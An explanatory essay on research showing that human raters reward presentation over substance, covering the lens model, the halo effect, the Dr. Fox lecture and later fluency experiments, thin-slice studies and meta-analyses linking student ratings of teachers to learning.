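# When people judge people: how evaluation rewards style over substance, and what this teaches about training AI on human ratings

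## What does it mean to reward style over substance?

People who judge lectures, essays, job candidates or concerts can rarely measure quality directly, so they infer it from what they see and hear, and appearance or manner can affect the verdict. Nisbett and Wilson's *The Halo Effect* (1977) describes a 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall that showed this. Male college students gave an essay substantially higher marks when they believed the woman who wrote it was attractive than when they believed she was unattractive. The gap was especially wide when the essay was poor.

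Evaluators, or raters, are people who score a performance or choose between performances, like the students in that experiment. Substance is the quality the score should reflect, such as how good an essay is, how much a class learned, or how accurate a witness is. Style covers features of presentation that can change while substance stays the same, such as the supposed author's looks. A cue is any observable feature from which an evaluator infers quality, including substantive ones such as a factual error in the essay. A criterion is an independent measure of substance that researchers use to check the ratings, such as an exam result for a course or later output for a job interview.

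Style is sometimes a fair sign of substance. A clear talk often comes from someone who understands the subject, so a listener who gives credit for clarity may be judging well. Ratings reward style over substance when they follow style more closely than its connection with substance justifies. Showing this requires measuring both how closely ratings follow style and how closely style is connected with substance.

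### The lens model

Psychologists do this with the lens model. Egon Brunswik developed it for visual perception from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, *Brunswik's Lens Model*, 2025). An observer must infer the size of a distant object from cues such as the image on the retina. Brunswik drew the object on one side, the judgment on the other and the cues in between, like a lens. In 1955 Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical psychologists' judgments, and researchers have since used it to study doctors, weather forecasters, investors and personnel staff.

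Each cue in the model has two correlations. A correlation of 0 means that two things have no linear relation, 1 means that they rise in perfect step, and a negative value means that one tends to fall as the other rises. The cue's correlation with the criterion is called its ecological validity, or cue validity, and its correlation with the rating is called its cue utilization. As a first test, an evaluator relies too much on a cue if its utilization exceeds its validity.

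An invented example shows how this works and where the first test needs correcting. Suppose two teachers, Anna and Ben, mark the same large pile of essays, and someone knows each essay's true quality. Two cues matter, the essay's length and the number of claims it backs with evidence. The cues are unrelated, and everything else that affects the teachers' marks is random.

| Cue (invented figures) | Correlation with true quality | Correlation with Anna's marks | Correlation with Ben's marks |
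|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Backed claims | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Longer essays tend to be somewhat better, so length deserves some credit, but Ben gives it far too much and gives evidence too little. In this simple set-up, the correlation between marks and true quality is the sum of the products along each row. That gives 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.60 for Anna and 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.48 for Ben.

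Anna's marks also correlate more strongly with length (0.40) than true quality does (0.30), even though she weights the cues correctly. She counts evidence twice as heavily as length, which matches the ratio of their validities. Her marks follow length more closely because true quality depends partly on things that neither cue captures, and these lower each cue's correlation with quality but not with marks built from the cues. To correct for this, we divide each cue's validity by R<sub>e</sub>, the correlation between true quality and the best prediction anyone could make from the cues. Here R<sub>e</sub> is √(0.30² + 0.60²), or 0.67, so the marks of a perfectly consistent ideal marker would correlate with length at 0.30 / 0.67, or 0.45. Anna's correlation is below that figure and Ben's is well above it.

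The same reasoning yields a general formula, the lens model equation, which Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, used to compare five decades of studies:

r<sub>a</sub> = G · R<sub>e</sub> · R<sub>s</sub> + C · √((1 − R<sub>e</sub>²)(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²))

Accuracy, r<sub>a</sub>, is the correlation between judgment and criterion. G measures how well the evaluator's weights match the right ones, R<sub>e</sub> measures how well the cues can predict the criterion, and R<sub>s</sub> measures how consistently the evaluator applies the weights. C captures what a simple weighted sum misses, such as a useful cue the researchers left out. Anna and Ben are equally consistent (R<sub>s</sub> = 0.89) and judge the same essays, so the difference in their accuracy comes entirely from G, which is 1 for Anna and 0.80 for Ben.

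Karelaia and Hogarth found a mean accuracy of 0.55 across 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. Three sources contributed roughly equally to the lost accuracy: judges gave cues the wrong weights (mean matching, or G, was 0.81), applied their weights inconsistently (mean consistency was 0.80), and relied on cues that predicted the outcome imperfectly (mean predictability was 0.79). Matching averaged 0.71 in tasks with more than three cues and 0.88 in simpler ones. This matters for lectures and interviews, which give an evaluator dozens of cues at once.

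### The validity coefficient

The correlation between ratings and the criterion, r<sub>a</sub>, is what researchers who study tests and ratings call the validity coefficient. In Hammond's 1955 study, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to Rorschach inkblots, and Hammond compared the estimates with scores on a standard IQ test. Kaufmann and colleagues report a median validity coefficient of 0.47.

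Whether 0.47 is good or bad is hard to feel from the number alone. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, derived a way to turn any correlation into a probability. Pick two performers at random. If ratings and quality both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution and have correlation r, the chance that the higher-rated performer is also the better one is

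1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The derivation is short. The higher-rated performer is the better one exactly when the difference in ratings and the difference in quality have the same sign. On a common scale, the difference in quality equals r times the difference in ratings plus √(1 − r²) times an independent random term. Plot the difference in ratings against that random term, and the resulting point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The directions in which the two signs agree fill a share of the circle equal to the formula.

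| Validity coefficient | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the higher-rated of two is better | 50% | 53% | 56% | 60% | 64% | 67% | 70% | 80% | 86% |

East Carolina University's statistics handout *CL* uses height as an example. In Karl Pearson's 1896 data, fathers' and sons' heights had a correlation of 0.40, so if Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son. Hammond's clinicians, whose judgments had a correlation of 0.47 with IQ, would have picked the patient with the higher IQ about 66% of the time. Ben would have picked the better essay about as often, and Anna would have done so 70% of the time.

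Guessing would identify the better of two performers 50% of the time, so a coefficient of 0.20 is a modest gain over chance, even when a large study has firmly established it. Each percentage in the table is an average over all possible pairs. The higher-rated performer is the better one less often than that average when the two are close in quality, and more often when they are far apart.

### The halo effect

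The cues discussed so far each affect the rating separately, but one impression can also change how an evaluator interprets all the others. In 1920 Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect, in which an overall impression of a person influences judgments of their separate qualities. In its mild form, evaluators use the overall impression to guess at what they don't know, as when voters who like a politician assume that his policies are sound. Nisbett and Wilson asked whether liking someone also alters judgments of things the evaluator can see directly.

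They argued that correlations among ratings could not settle this. Pleasant people may really be better looking on average. Raters may also differ in taste. For example, a football player may like hearty manners and brawn, while a drama student may like wit and a lean face. If hearty people tend to be brawny and witty people tend to have lean faces, each rater's scores for likability and looks will correlate even though neither judgment influenced the other.

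They therefore filmed one instructor twice. He was a French-speaking Belgian with a fairly strong accent, and in both seven-minute interviews he answered the same questions about his teaching. In the warm version he said that he encouraged discussion and found it stimulating. In the cold version he said that he set weekly quizzes because he could not trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 students at the University of Michigan watched one version. On an eight-point scale of liking, the warm instructor averaged 5.48 and the cold one 3.18. Substantial majorities found his physical appearance appealing in the warm version and irritating in the cold one, and his mannerisms divided the two groups similarly. The warm group was about evenly split on his accent, while nearly everyone in the cold group disliked it.

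To check whether he had simply smiled more when playing the warm part, Nisbett and Wilson showed both films without sound to 34 other students. These students rated his appearance and mannerisms almost identically in the two, which meant that what he said had changed how he looked to the students who heard him. The silent films could not rule out that he softened his accent in the warm version, so the result for accent is less secure.

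The students did not notice the effect. Most of those asked whether liking him had influenced their other ratings said it had not, and most held to this under close questioning. Students who had seen the cold version tended to report the reverse influence, saying that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. So when evaluators sincerely say they judged each quality on its own, that is weak evidence that they did.

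Nisbett and Wilson found that the man's attitudes affected how people rated his looks, but they did not measure how well he taught. A later experiment, *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, comes closer to ratings of substance. Students led to expect a warm person judged a lecturer a more effective teacher than students led to expect a cold one did. In *Investigating Halo and Ceiling Effects in Student Evaluations of Instruction*, 537 students rated a videotaped lecture in which researchers had made particular teaching behaviours good or bad. The halo effect persisted even though the questionnaire had features designed to resist it.

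Halo can make ratings more valid when the overall impression predicts the specific quality being rated. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a pilot study of interview ratings, takes this point from earlier work by Murphy and colleagues. The study also describes a case where the impression did not predict the quality. Raters who saw only photographs of university students expected the attractive ones to do better academically, but attractiveness had no correlation with the students' actual performance.

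### Three kinds of evidence

Some experiments, such as the one that gave an essay two supposed authors, vary style and hold content fixed. The original "Dr. Fox" lecture, a nearly empty talk that an actor gave to professionals, is not one of them, because it had no second version for comparison. When the experimenter randomly assigns evaluators to versions, a difference in ratings must come from the difference in style. This is the best evidence that style has an effect. It is much weaker evidence of how often evaluators go wrong outside the laboratory, because the experimenter has removed any link that normally exists between style and quality. *Errors and Mistakes* (Funder, 1987) distinguishes an error, which is a departure from the correct answer to an artificial problem, from a mistake in ordinary life. An error need not be a mistake, because the same habit of judgment may usually give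 the right answer in ordinary life.

*Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* (Forsgren, Mandl and Karreskog Rehbinder, 2025) shows experimentally how such a habit can form. Participants repeatedly chose one of three shapes for money, and for about 300 of them the computer had already selected one shape as a default. The researchers varied from person to person how often the default was the best buy. In 12 test rounds mixed in with the others, the default carried no information, but people still followed it in proportion to how well it had predicted the best buy in earlier rounds. They were applying what they had learned, though their choices would have looked like a bias to anyone who saw only the test rounds. Evaluators who reward a fluent speaker of nonsense may be doing the same, if the fluent speakers they have met mostly knew their subject.

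To find out whether evaluators go wrong, researchers compare their ratings with a criterion and report a validity coefficient. A low coefficient is not enough to show that evaluators rewarded style. By the lens model equation, it may come from poorly weighted cues, inconsistent judgments or cues that predict little, and errors in the criterion usually lower it further. The criterion may also be a rating itself. In *When eyes outvote ears* (Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez, 2026), 104 people tried to pick the winners of violin competitions from sets of three semi-final clips. They were right 50.5% of the time with silent video and 35.1% with sound alone, which was no better than guessing (33%). But the winners had been chosen by a jury. Either good violinists move in a recognisable way or the jurors were also watching as much as listening, and we cannot tell which from these data.

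Earlier experiments also give reason to doubt that sight beats sound in general. Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018), in *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, reproduced the advantage of silent video with clips from the study that first reported it, but the advantage disappeared with new clips. When they paired winners with players eliminated in earlier rounds, people who heard only the sound picked the winner 68.4% of the time, and people who watched silent video did so 45.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Visual cues may matter most when the performers play almost equally well.

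Performers also adapt to the people who judge them. Suppose Ben's students discover that he likes long essays and pad their work until length is unrelated to quality. Ben marks exactly as before, but his validity coefficient drops from 0.48 to 0.24, and his chance of picking the better of two essays drops from 66% to 58%. Detecting this effect requires a study of performers who change their behaviour to win ratings. A laboratory experiment with fixed content would miss it, as would a validity study done before the padding began.

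*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, an online labour market that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The tool made their letters match the job posts more closely. After its introduction, the correlation between a letter's fit to the post and callbacks fell by 52%, with a larger fall among experienced employers, and employers put more weight on work histories. In the terms of the lens model, employers lowered their utilization of a cue, presumably because it had become a poorer guide to ability. The callback figures cover only the employers' side of the lens. Data on how well the workers did the job would be needed to tell whether the letters had lost validity and whether the switch to work histories led to better hires.

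## Can delivery alone earn a lecturer good ratings?

Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly reported the "Dr. Fox" lecture in 1973. Researchers have since cited it hundreds of times, and opponents of student ratings still use it as proof that the ratings are invalid. According to Knight's *The Dr. Fox Effect*, the three hypothesized that a sufficiently impressive lecture could satisfy experienced students that they had learned, even if its content was irrelevant, contradictory and meaningless.

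### The 1973 lecture

The researchers hired an actor who looked distinguished and sounded authoritative, and gave him a false but impressive biography (summarised in Armstrong, 1980). As Dr. Myron L. Fox, an expert on mathematics and human behaviour, he spoke on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". He knew nothing about game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, or about training doctors, and worked from a five-page *Scientific American* article written for lay readers. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues report in *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors* that he made the talk meaningless by referring to vague abstractions without clarifying them, repeating and contradicting himself, and telling funny stories unrelated to the topic. The talk lasted an hour, followed by half an hour of discussion.

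Three audiences, totalling 55 people, evaluated him. According to *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, a forum discussion of the original paper, they were 11 people at a teacher training conference, 11 mental health educators, and 33 educators and administrators taking a graduate course in educational philosophy. Over 90% of the conference audience thought the lecture was interesting and well organised, had good examples, and stimulated their thinking. At least one listener claimed to have read Dr. Fox's publications. Nobody reported suspecting a hoax.

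These results are weaker than they look, partly because the 1973 study had no comparison lecture. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the approval was due to Fox's delivery. Audiences at professional events may approve of nearly every speaker, and these listeners might have rated a meaningful lecture even higher. Some retellings wrongly describe a comparison. For example, Didau (2026), in *The Dr Fox Effect*, mentions a second group who heard a real scientist.

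The questionnaire also made approval easy. Listeners could answer only yes or no, so they couldn't express a lukewarm opinion, and people tend to agree with statements they are given. Several items had little to do with whether the talk made sense. Fox did seem interested in his subject and may well have presented it in an interesting way, so a listener could honestly answer yes to both items and still have understood nothing. Some written comments hint at this. One listener found the talk too intellectual, and another felt that Fox left out the last few phrases that would have tied his ideas together. Both seem to have got lost and blamed themselves or a small flaw in the talk.

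The most serious gap is that Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly neither tested their listeners nor asked them how much they had learned, yet concluded that satisfaction might be little more than an illusion of having learned. A year later, Ware himself acknowledged in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (Ware and Williams, 1974) that without such measures nobody could know whether any illusion had occurred.

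### Varying content and delivery separately

Earlier researchers had asked lecturers to deliver one script with more or less animation, and found that listeners learned more from the animated version, but they had collected no ratings. Ware and Williams ran the experiment that the original study lacked, and measured both learning and ratings. They filmed the actor who had played Fox giving six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. Two covered 26 teaching points, two covered 14 and two covered 4. To fill the time in the lectures with fewer points, he described experiments without giving their results, told unrelated stories, announced what he was going to cover, and repeated himself. He gave one lecture in each pair with enthusiasm, humour and warmth, and the other flatly.

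The researchers randomly divided students at Southern Illinois University among the six films and analysed complete data from 207 of them. This time nobody introduced the lecturer, so false credentials could not have raised his ratings. The students filled in an 18-item rating form and took a 26-item multiple-choice test.

| Delivery | Teaching points covered | Mean rating | Mean test score (out of 26) |
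|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Expressive | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Expressive | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

When the actor spoke flatly, students rated the lecture with the most content 14 points higher than the one with the least. When he spoke expressively, the gap shrank to 4 points, and none of the differences among the three expressive lectures was statistically significant. The expressive lecture with 4 teaching points scored slightly higher than the flat lecture with 26, though chance could explain that difference.

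Ware and Williams's results suggest that expressive delivery greatly weakened the connection between ratings and content. Their own conclusion, that ratings of an expressive lecturer are insensitive to content, is a little too strong. They observed a 4-point gap between the fullest and emptiest expressive lectures, but with about 35 students per film, the true gap could have been as large as ten points.

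Expressive delivery raised test scores as well as ratings. Students who heard 4 teaching points delivered expressively did as well on the test as students who heard 26 delivered flatly. They can't have learned the 22 points that the lecturer left out, so guessing and prior knowledge must account for much of their score. Ware and Williams also suspected that an engaging lecturer might make students try harder on the test without teaching them more. If that were the whole explanation, expressiveness should have helped about equally at every level of content. But it added 3.0 marks with 26 teaching points, 3.2 with 14 and only 1.1 with 4. This suggests that expressiveness helped students learn the material in the lecture, although the differences between these gains could be due to chance.

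So the students were right to give some credit for delivery. To see whether they gave too much, we can compare ratings and test scores by measuring both in standard deviations, the typical distance of individual scores from the average. We calculated the figures below from the published means and spreads.

| Change in the lecture | Effect on ratings | Effect on test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Flat to expressive delivery | 1.3 | 0.7 |
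| 4 to 26 teaching points | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Delivery mattered slightly more than content for the test scores, but nearly twice as much as content for the ratings. In lens model terms, students used a valid cue but gave it too much weight.

Later experiments made delivery look less useful for learning. *Educational Seduction*, a 1982 review by Abrami, Leventhal and Perry, pooled the Dr. Fox experiments and found that expressiveness had a substantial effect on ratings but a small one on achievement, while content did the reverse. This is stronger evidence than the 1974 experiment that students overweight delivery, but the size of the overweighting still depends on what the experimenters chose to compare. Few real courses differ as much in content as a lecture with 26 points and one with 4, and few lecturers speak as flatly as an actor instructed to do so. If colleagues in a department all cover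 the same syllabus, delivery may be the main difference students notice.

The students' reasons for listening also matter. Marsh and Ware (1981), in *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales*, reanalysed data from experiments in this series in which some students knew before the lecture that they would earn rewards for correct test answers. The Dr. Fox effect did not appear in that condition, which is the one most like a course with an exam. Expressiveness raised ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm, as it should, and content raised ratings of his knowledge and organisation. So students with a reason to care about content can notice it, at least when they can rate it separately from enthusiasm, but a single overall score would hide this.

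### Showing the original film again

Four decades after the first lecture, Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to several samples of students and followed the original method. They then changed the details that critics had blamed for the result. Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, describes the variations:

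- To counter the habit of agreeing, they reversed the wording of the questions, and in some conditions warned students about that habit outright.
- They replaced the yes/no answers with six-point scales.
- To remove the effect of prestige, they dropped the introduction that presented Fox as a world authority.
- They showed the film to graduate students who had studied game theory, in case the first audiences had been too ignorant of the subject to object.

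Students rated Fox favourably in every version, so it is hard to dismiss the 1973 ratings as the product of a poor questionnaire or a deferential audience.

Peer and Babad then asked the students whether they had learned anything, which the original researchers had not done. The students had enjoyed the lecture, but almost all of them said they had not learned anything, however the question was worded. Peer and Babad therefore ruled out "educational seduction", the idea that Fox's charm had tricked people into believing they had learned.

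This result means that the students weren't deceived, but their ratings can still mislead others. When a student knows she has learned nothing and still gives the lecturer good marks, those marks accurately reflect that she enjoyed the lecture. A dean who reads them as a measure of teaching will be misled, even though the student knows how little she learned, unless the form asks about learning.

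According to Kurtz, the citation researcher Mikhail Simkin wrote to 70 authors who had cited the 1973 paper, and only five of the 48 who replied had watched the film. Babad admitted that he had also cited the paper without seeing the film, and said that watching it had changed his mind and led to the new study.

### Smooth and halting instructors

Asking students about their learning works well when the lecture is nonsense, but it may work less well when the lecture has real content and the lecturer merely makes it sound easy. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easy information feels to take in. Shana Carpenter and her colleagues have tested whether a fluent lecturer leads students to overestimate how much they have learned.

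In an experiment that Carpenter, Wilford, Kornell and Mullaney published in 2013, one instructor recorded the same short script twice. In the fluent version, she stood facing the camera and explained a scientific concept confidently without notes. In the halting version, she hunched over a desk, read from notes, stumbled and paused awkwardly. Students who watched the fluent version rated her 4.2 out of 5, and those who watched the halting version rated her 1.5. The first group predicted they would remember about twice as much as they did, while the second predicted their scores fairly accurately. The two groups' actual scores did not differ significantly.

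Those videos lasted about a minute and contained ten simple ideas. A bad lecturer may do most of her damage later in a lecture, when students get bored or stop following. Carpenter and colleagues therefore used material from a real class to make a 22-minute lecture on signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from background noise. Both versions had the same slides, animations and script, and the instructor never appeared on screen. Only her voice differed, sounding calm and confident in one version and hesitant in the other, with frequent "ums" and sentences that trailed off. They ran three experiments, which differed mainly in how long students waited before taking a 20-item test.

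| Time of test | Students analysed | Predicted score (fluent / halting) | Actual score (fluent / halting) | Fluent instructor's lead in rated effectiveness, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 70 | 62% / 62% | 66% / 65% | 1.26 |
| After 10 minutes | 102 | 44% / 48% | 56% / 62% | 0.53 |
| After a day | 91 | 63% / 57% | 60% / 52% | 1.14 |

The fluent voice earned better ratings in every experiment, including ratings of the instructor's knowledge, although both groups heard identical information. Fluency made no detectable difference to test scores in the first two experiments and gave a small advantage in the third, when the test came a day later. A fluent lecture might slow forgetting, which only a delayed test would reveal, but one result out of three that just passed the usual threshold of significance is weak evidence for that. Across the three experiments combined,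 the fluent group's advantage was less than one percentage point, though the data are consistent with a true advantage of up to about five.

The 22-minute lecture also largely removed the overconfidence seen in 2013, and the two groups' average predictions did not differ significantly. In the third experiment, Carpenter and colleagues asked students what they had based their predictions on, and most pointed to the difficulty of the material or their own ability to learn. Among those who said they had relied on the instructor, the 12 in the fluent group overestimated their scores, but the 21 in the halting group did not. These groups are small and self-selected, so the comparison is suggestive at best. It does fit the 2013 result, in which a minute of talk with no slides gave students little to judge by except the speaker.

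Fluency misled students' predictions again in *Effects of lecture fluency and instructor experience on students' judgments of learning* (2020), a pair of experiments in which researchers told students beforehand that the instructor was experienced or inexperienced. The label had no significant effect. Smooth delivery raised students' predictions and their ratings of the lecture but left test scores unchanged. Delivery apparently influenced students more than what they had been told about the instructor, which fits the replication in which Fox did just as well without his grand introduction.

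Taken with Peer and Babad's result, these experiments suggest that asking students how much they learned is a better safeguard against empty lectures than against polished ones. Students can tell when a lecture contained nothing, but they are less reliable at predicting how much of a clear explanation they will remember the next day.

### When does delivery help people learn?

Unlike Carpenter's study, the most recent large study found that delivery improves learning. *Teacher's nonverbal expressiveness boosts students' attitudes and achievements* (Tikochinski, Babad and Hammer, 2025) reports three controlled experiments on online teaching, with six samples and 1,465 participants, that varied the teacher's nonverbal expressiveness. The expressive version earned the teacher and the lecture better ratings, and raised achievement across multiple samples.

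Their explanation is motivation. Every sample reached about the same high level of achievement with the expressive teacher, but scores varied widely between samples with the inexpressive one, which the researchers attribute to differences in the groups' initial motivation. In two further studies, they tried to motivate people by rewarding excellent performance or by presenting the teacher as highly prestigious. Both raised scores to the same level as expressive teaching did. On this account, expressive delivery holds the attention of students who would otherwise lose interest, and should do little for students who are already trying hard.

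Carpenter's data are a partial test of whether delivery improves learning mainly by making students want to listen. By their own ratings, her students were not very motivated, averaging between 1.9 and 3.0 on a five-point scale, so they had plenty of room to benefit. In the first two experiments, the fluent voice raised neither their motivation nor their scores. In the third, students who heard the fluent voice reported somewhat more motivation (2.95 against 2.55, a borderline difference) and also scored higher. Three experiments can't establish a pattern, but these results are consistent with that explanation.

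Lecture length explains less. It could account for the lack of any benefit in 2013, since almost anyone can pay attention for a minute. But a 22-minute lecture full of "ums" should have been long enough for an audience to stop paying attention, and two of the three experiments at that length still found no benefit.

A stronger contrast between the two versions doesn't explain the disagreement either, at least judging by students' reactions. The 2013 ratings were far apart, at 4.2 and 1.5, but students showed no detectable gain in learning. The kind of contrast may matter more. Carpenter and her colleagues compared smooth speech with stumbling speech, and students in the longer lecture could only hear the instructor. Tikochinski and colleagues varied the nonverbal behaviour that conveys enthusiasm. Fluency and enthusiasm don't always go together. If attention is what matters, enthusiasm should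 help more than smoothness, but none of these experiments varied the two separately.

We can't tell from the older experiments whether delivery alone earns good ratings. In several of them, the expressive lecturer told jokes and personal stories that the flat lecturer left out, so the lectures differed in words as well as delivery. The jokes and stories taught nothing about the topic, but they may have given students a rest or a reason to keep listening.

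All these experiments also differ from a real course in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. Participants sat through whatever lecture they were assigned. In a real course a dull lecturer may lose students altogether, and in the 2020 experiments students who saw the fluent lecture were more willing to attend the class. Over a semester, better attendance could produce a benefit that a test straight after one filmed lecture would not detect. Such a test also comes too early to show whether students who learned little from a dull lecture catch up by reading the textbook before the exam, which would shrink the difference.

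### Judging teachers from a few silent seconds

The experiments so far varied how one lecturer behaved in front of different groups. Other studies leave teachers' behaviour unchanged and measure how well an outsider can predict their ratings from their manner alone. The outsider sees a "thin slice" of behaviour, a few seconds of video, often without sound.

Ambady and Rosenthal (1993), in *Half a Minute*, took films of 13 graduate students teaching undergraduate classes at a private university. They cut three ten-second clips from each film, one each from the beginning, middle and end of the class, and removed the sound. Nine undergraduates who did not know the teachers rated them on 15 traits, such as warmth, confidence and enthusiasm. The average of these ratings correlated at 0.76 with the ratings the teachers' own students gave at the end of the semester. Dunlap's formula for turning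 a correlation into a probability implies that strangers who had seen 30 silent seconds of each of two teachers would pick the higher-rated one about 77% of the time.

Looking optimistic (0.84), confident (0.82) and dominant (0.79) correlated most strongly with the students' ratings, and looking honest much less so (0.32). Teachers who fidgeted with their hands got lower ratings (−0.70), while smiling made little difference. Good looks did not explain the result. Two other judges rated the teachers' attractiveness from a still image, and controlling for it lowered the main correlation only from 0.76 to 0.74.

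A second study, of 13 high school teachers, found a correlation of 0.68 with the principal's ratings. This is surprising because the principal had given every teacher a 4 or a 5 out of 5, which left little variation to predict. Ambady and Rosenthal then shortened the clips to five seconds and two seconds. The correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.71, with no clear decline as the clips got shorter, and averaged 0.59 across all clip lengths and both groups of teachers.

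There are three reasons to discount these numbers somewhat. With 13 teachers, a correlation of 0.76 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. Staff at the university's teaching centre had also picked the college teachers to cover a wide range of student ratings, and it is easier to tell the best from the worst than to rank people in the middle. Finally, the correlation uses the average rating of nine judges, and averaging cancels out individual quirks. Ambady and Rosenthal report reliabilities of 0.85 for that average and 0.36 for a typical single judge, which implies that one stranger's ratings would have correlated with the students' at about 0.76 × √(0.36/0.85), or 0.49.

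Ambady and Rosenthal found that strangers who saw a teacher's manner for seconds largely agreed with students who had known the teacher for months. The study can't show that people recognise a good teacher in half a minute, because it measured teaching quality by ratings. Ambady and Rosenthal acknowledged that student achievement, adjusted for ability, might be a better criterion, but such data are hard to get. They relied instead on earlier research linking student ratings to learning, a link that researchers have since disputed.

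The two groups may have agreed because a teacher's manner reveals real skill, so both were detecting good teaching. Or the students' ratings, even after a whole semester, may still have mostly reflected the manner that a stranger could see at once. The halo effect could contribute to this if students took an early liking to the teacher. Babad, Hammer and Sahar-Inbar argue that students form their impressions of a teacher's expressiveness at the start of a course, and that expressiveness can be trained, pointing to the long preparation behind TED talks. If they are right, a lecturer could raise her ratings by working on her delivery, whether or not her students learned more.

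Later studies with shorter clips and more teachers suggest that the link between manner and ratings is less uniform. In *Prediction of students' evaluations from brief instances of professors' nonverbal behavior*, Babad, Avni-Babad and Rosenthal (2004) filmed professors in 67 courses and showed judges nine-second clips from which they could not follow the content. Professors who made a good impression while lecturing got better ratings from their students at the end of the course, but those who made a good impression while interacting with students got worse ones. Their tentative explanation is that students give difficult courses lower ratings, and that professors in those courses may work harder to help struggling students. If so, some professors got lower ratings despite making a visible effort to teach.

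*Teachers' Brief Nonverbal Behaviors in Defined Instructional Situations Can Predict Students' Evaluations* (Babad, Avni-Babad and Rosenthal) found almost the opposite among high school teachers. Teachers who made a good impression while interacting with students or keeping discipline got better ratings, but those who did so while lecturing from the front got worse ones. Teachers whose manner differed most between high-achieving and low-achieving students got the lowest ratings. So the manner that goes with good ratings in a university lecture hall can go with bad ones in a school classroom, where students seem to care more about how a teacher treats them.

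## Do students learn more from teachers they rate highly?

A lecturer's manner affects her ratings, but the ratings could still identify good teachers if students of highly rated teachers learn more. To test this, researchers need a measure of learning that doesn't depend on the ratings.

### Comparing sections of one course

Every university records course grades, but they may not reflect how much students learned. Most teachers set and mark their own exams, so high grades may come from an easy exam or a generous marker. Different courses also attract different students. Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, mention a survey of 340 undergraduates in which nearly half were very interested in taking abnormal psychology and fewer than 10 were very interested in any statistics course. Because of this difference in interest, a statistics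 teacher may get lower ratings than an abnormal psychology teacher who teaches no better.

Comparing students within one class doesn't help either. They all had the same teacher, so if the students with the best grades also give the best ratings, the cause must be differences between the students.

Researchers study this question with multisection studies. Many universities split a large course into sections, each with its own teacher but with the same syllabus and final exam. Researchers collect ratings before the exam, then correlate the sections' average ratings with their average exam scores. Ideally, the university assigns students to sections at random. In practice, students usually choose their section, and stronger students may choose the same ones, so some researchers first adjust the exam scores for students' earlier grades or test scores.

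The precision of such a study depends heavily on the number of sections. A course with 300 students in ten sections gives only ten points for calculating a correlation.

### From 0.43 to nearly zero

In 1981 Peter Cohen published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier research) of 68 multisection studies from 41 publications. The average correlation between instructor ratings and student achievement was 0.43. If that figure were right, the higher-rated of two teachers would have the higher-scoring section about 64% of the time. Cohen concluded that students do a pretty good job of distinguishing teachers by how much they learned from them, and reviews and handbooks for new lecturers repeated this for decades.

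Cohen gave every study equal weight, although more than a third had ten or fewer sections. Correlations from so few sections vary widely by chance. Two 1953 studies by A. W. Bendig of introductory psychology, with five sections each, produced correlations of 0.89 and −0.80.

Random errors like these should cancel out in an average, but only if researchers publish low results as readily as high ones. The last row of this table shows the average correlation that would appear in print if ratings and learning were completely unrelated and researchers published every positive correlation and discarded every negative one.

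| Number of sections in each study | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest correlation that counts as statistically significant | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Average published correlation if the true value is zero | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Real selection is less crude, and journals did publish some strongly negative results. But any preference for positive or significant findings has the same kind of effect, and it leaves a recognisable pattern: small studies report higher correlations than large ones.

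Dennis Clayson noticed this pattern in a 2009 meta-analysis of 42 studies. The average correlation was 0.33 when he weighted the studies equally and 0.13 when he gave more weight to studies with more sections. But he had entered Cohen's whole meta-analysis as a single study with 35 sections, which distorted the weights, so Uttl and colleagues call the 0.13 meaningless.

They then searched the literature again and found 97 multisection studies, 40 of which had ten or fewer sections. To correct for the excess of high correlations among small studies, they estimated how the correlation changes with study size and extended the trend to an infinitely large study. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

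| Studies | Average correlation | After correction for small studies |
|---|---|---|
| All 97 | 0.23 (0.16 to 0.31) | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) |
| The 34 that adjusted for students' ability or prior learning | 0.16 (−0.02 to 0.32) | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.07) |

Uttl and colleagues conclude that ratings and learning are unrelated. That conclusion depends on the 34 studies in the bottom row, since a small positive correlation remained after the correction in the full set. They have good reason to prefer those 34, because without the adjustment a teacher can get credit for having able students.

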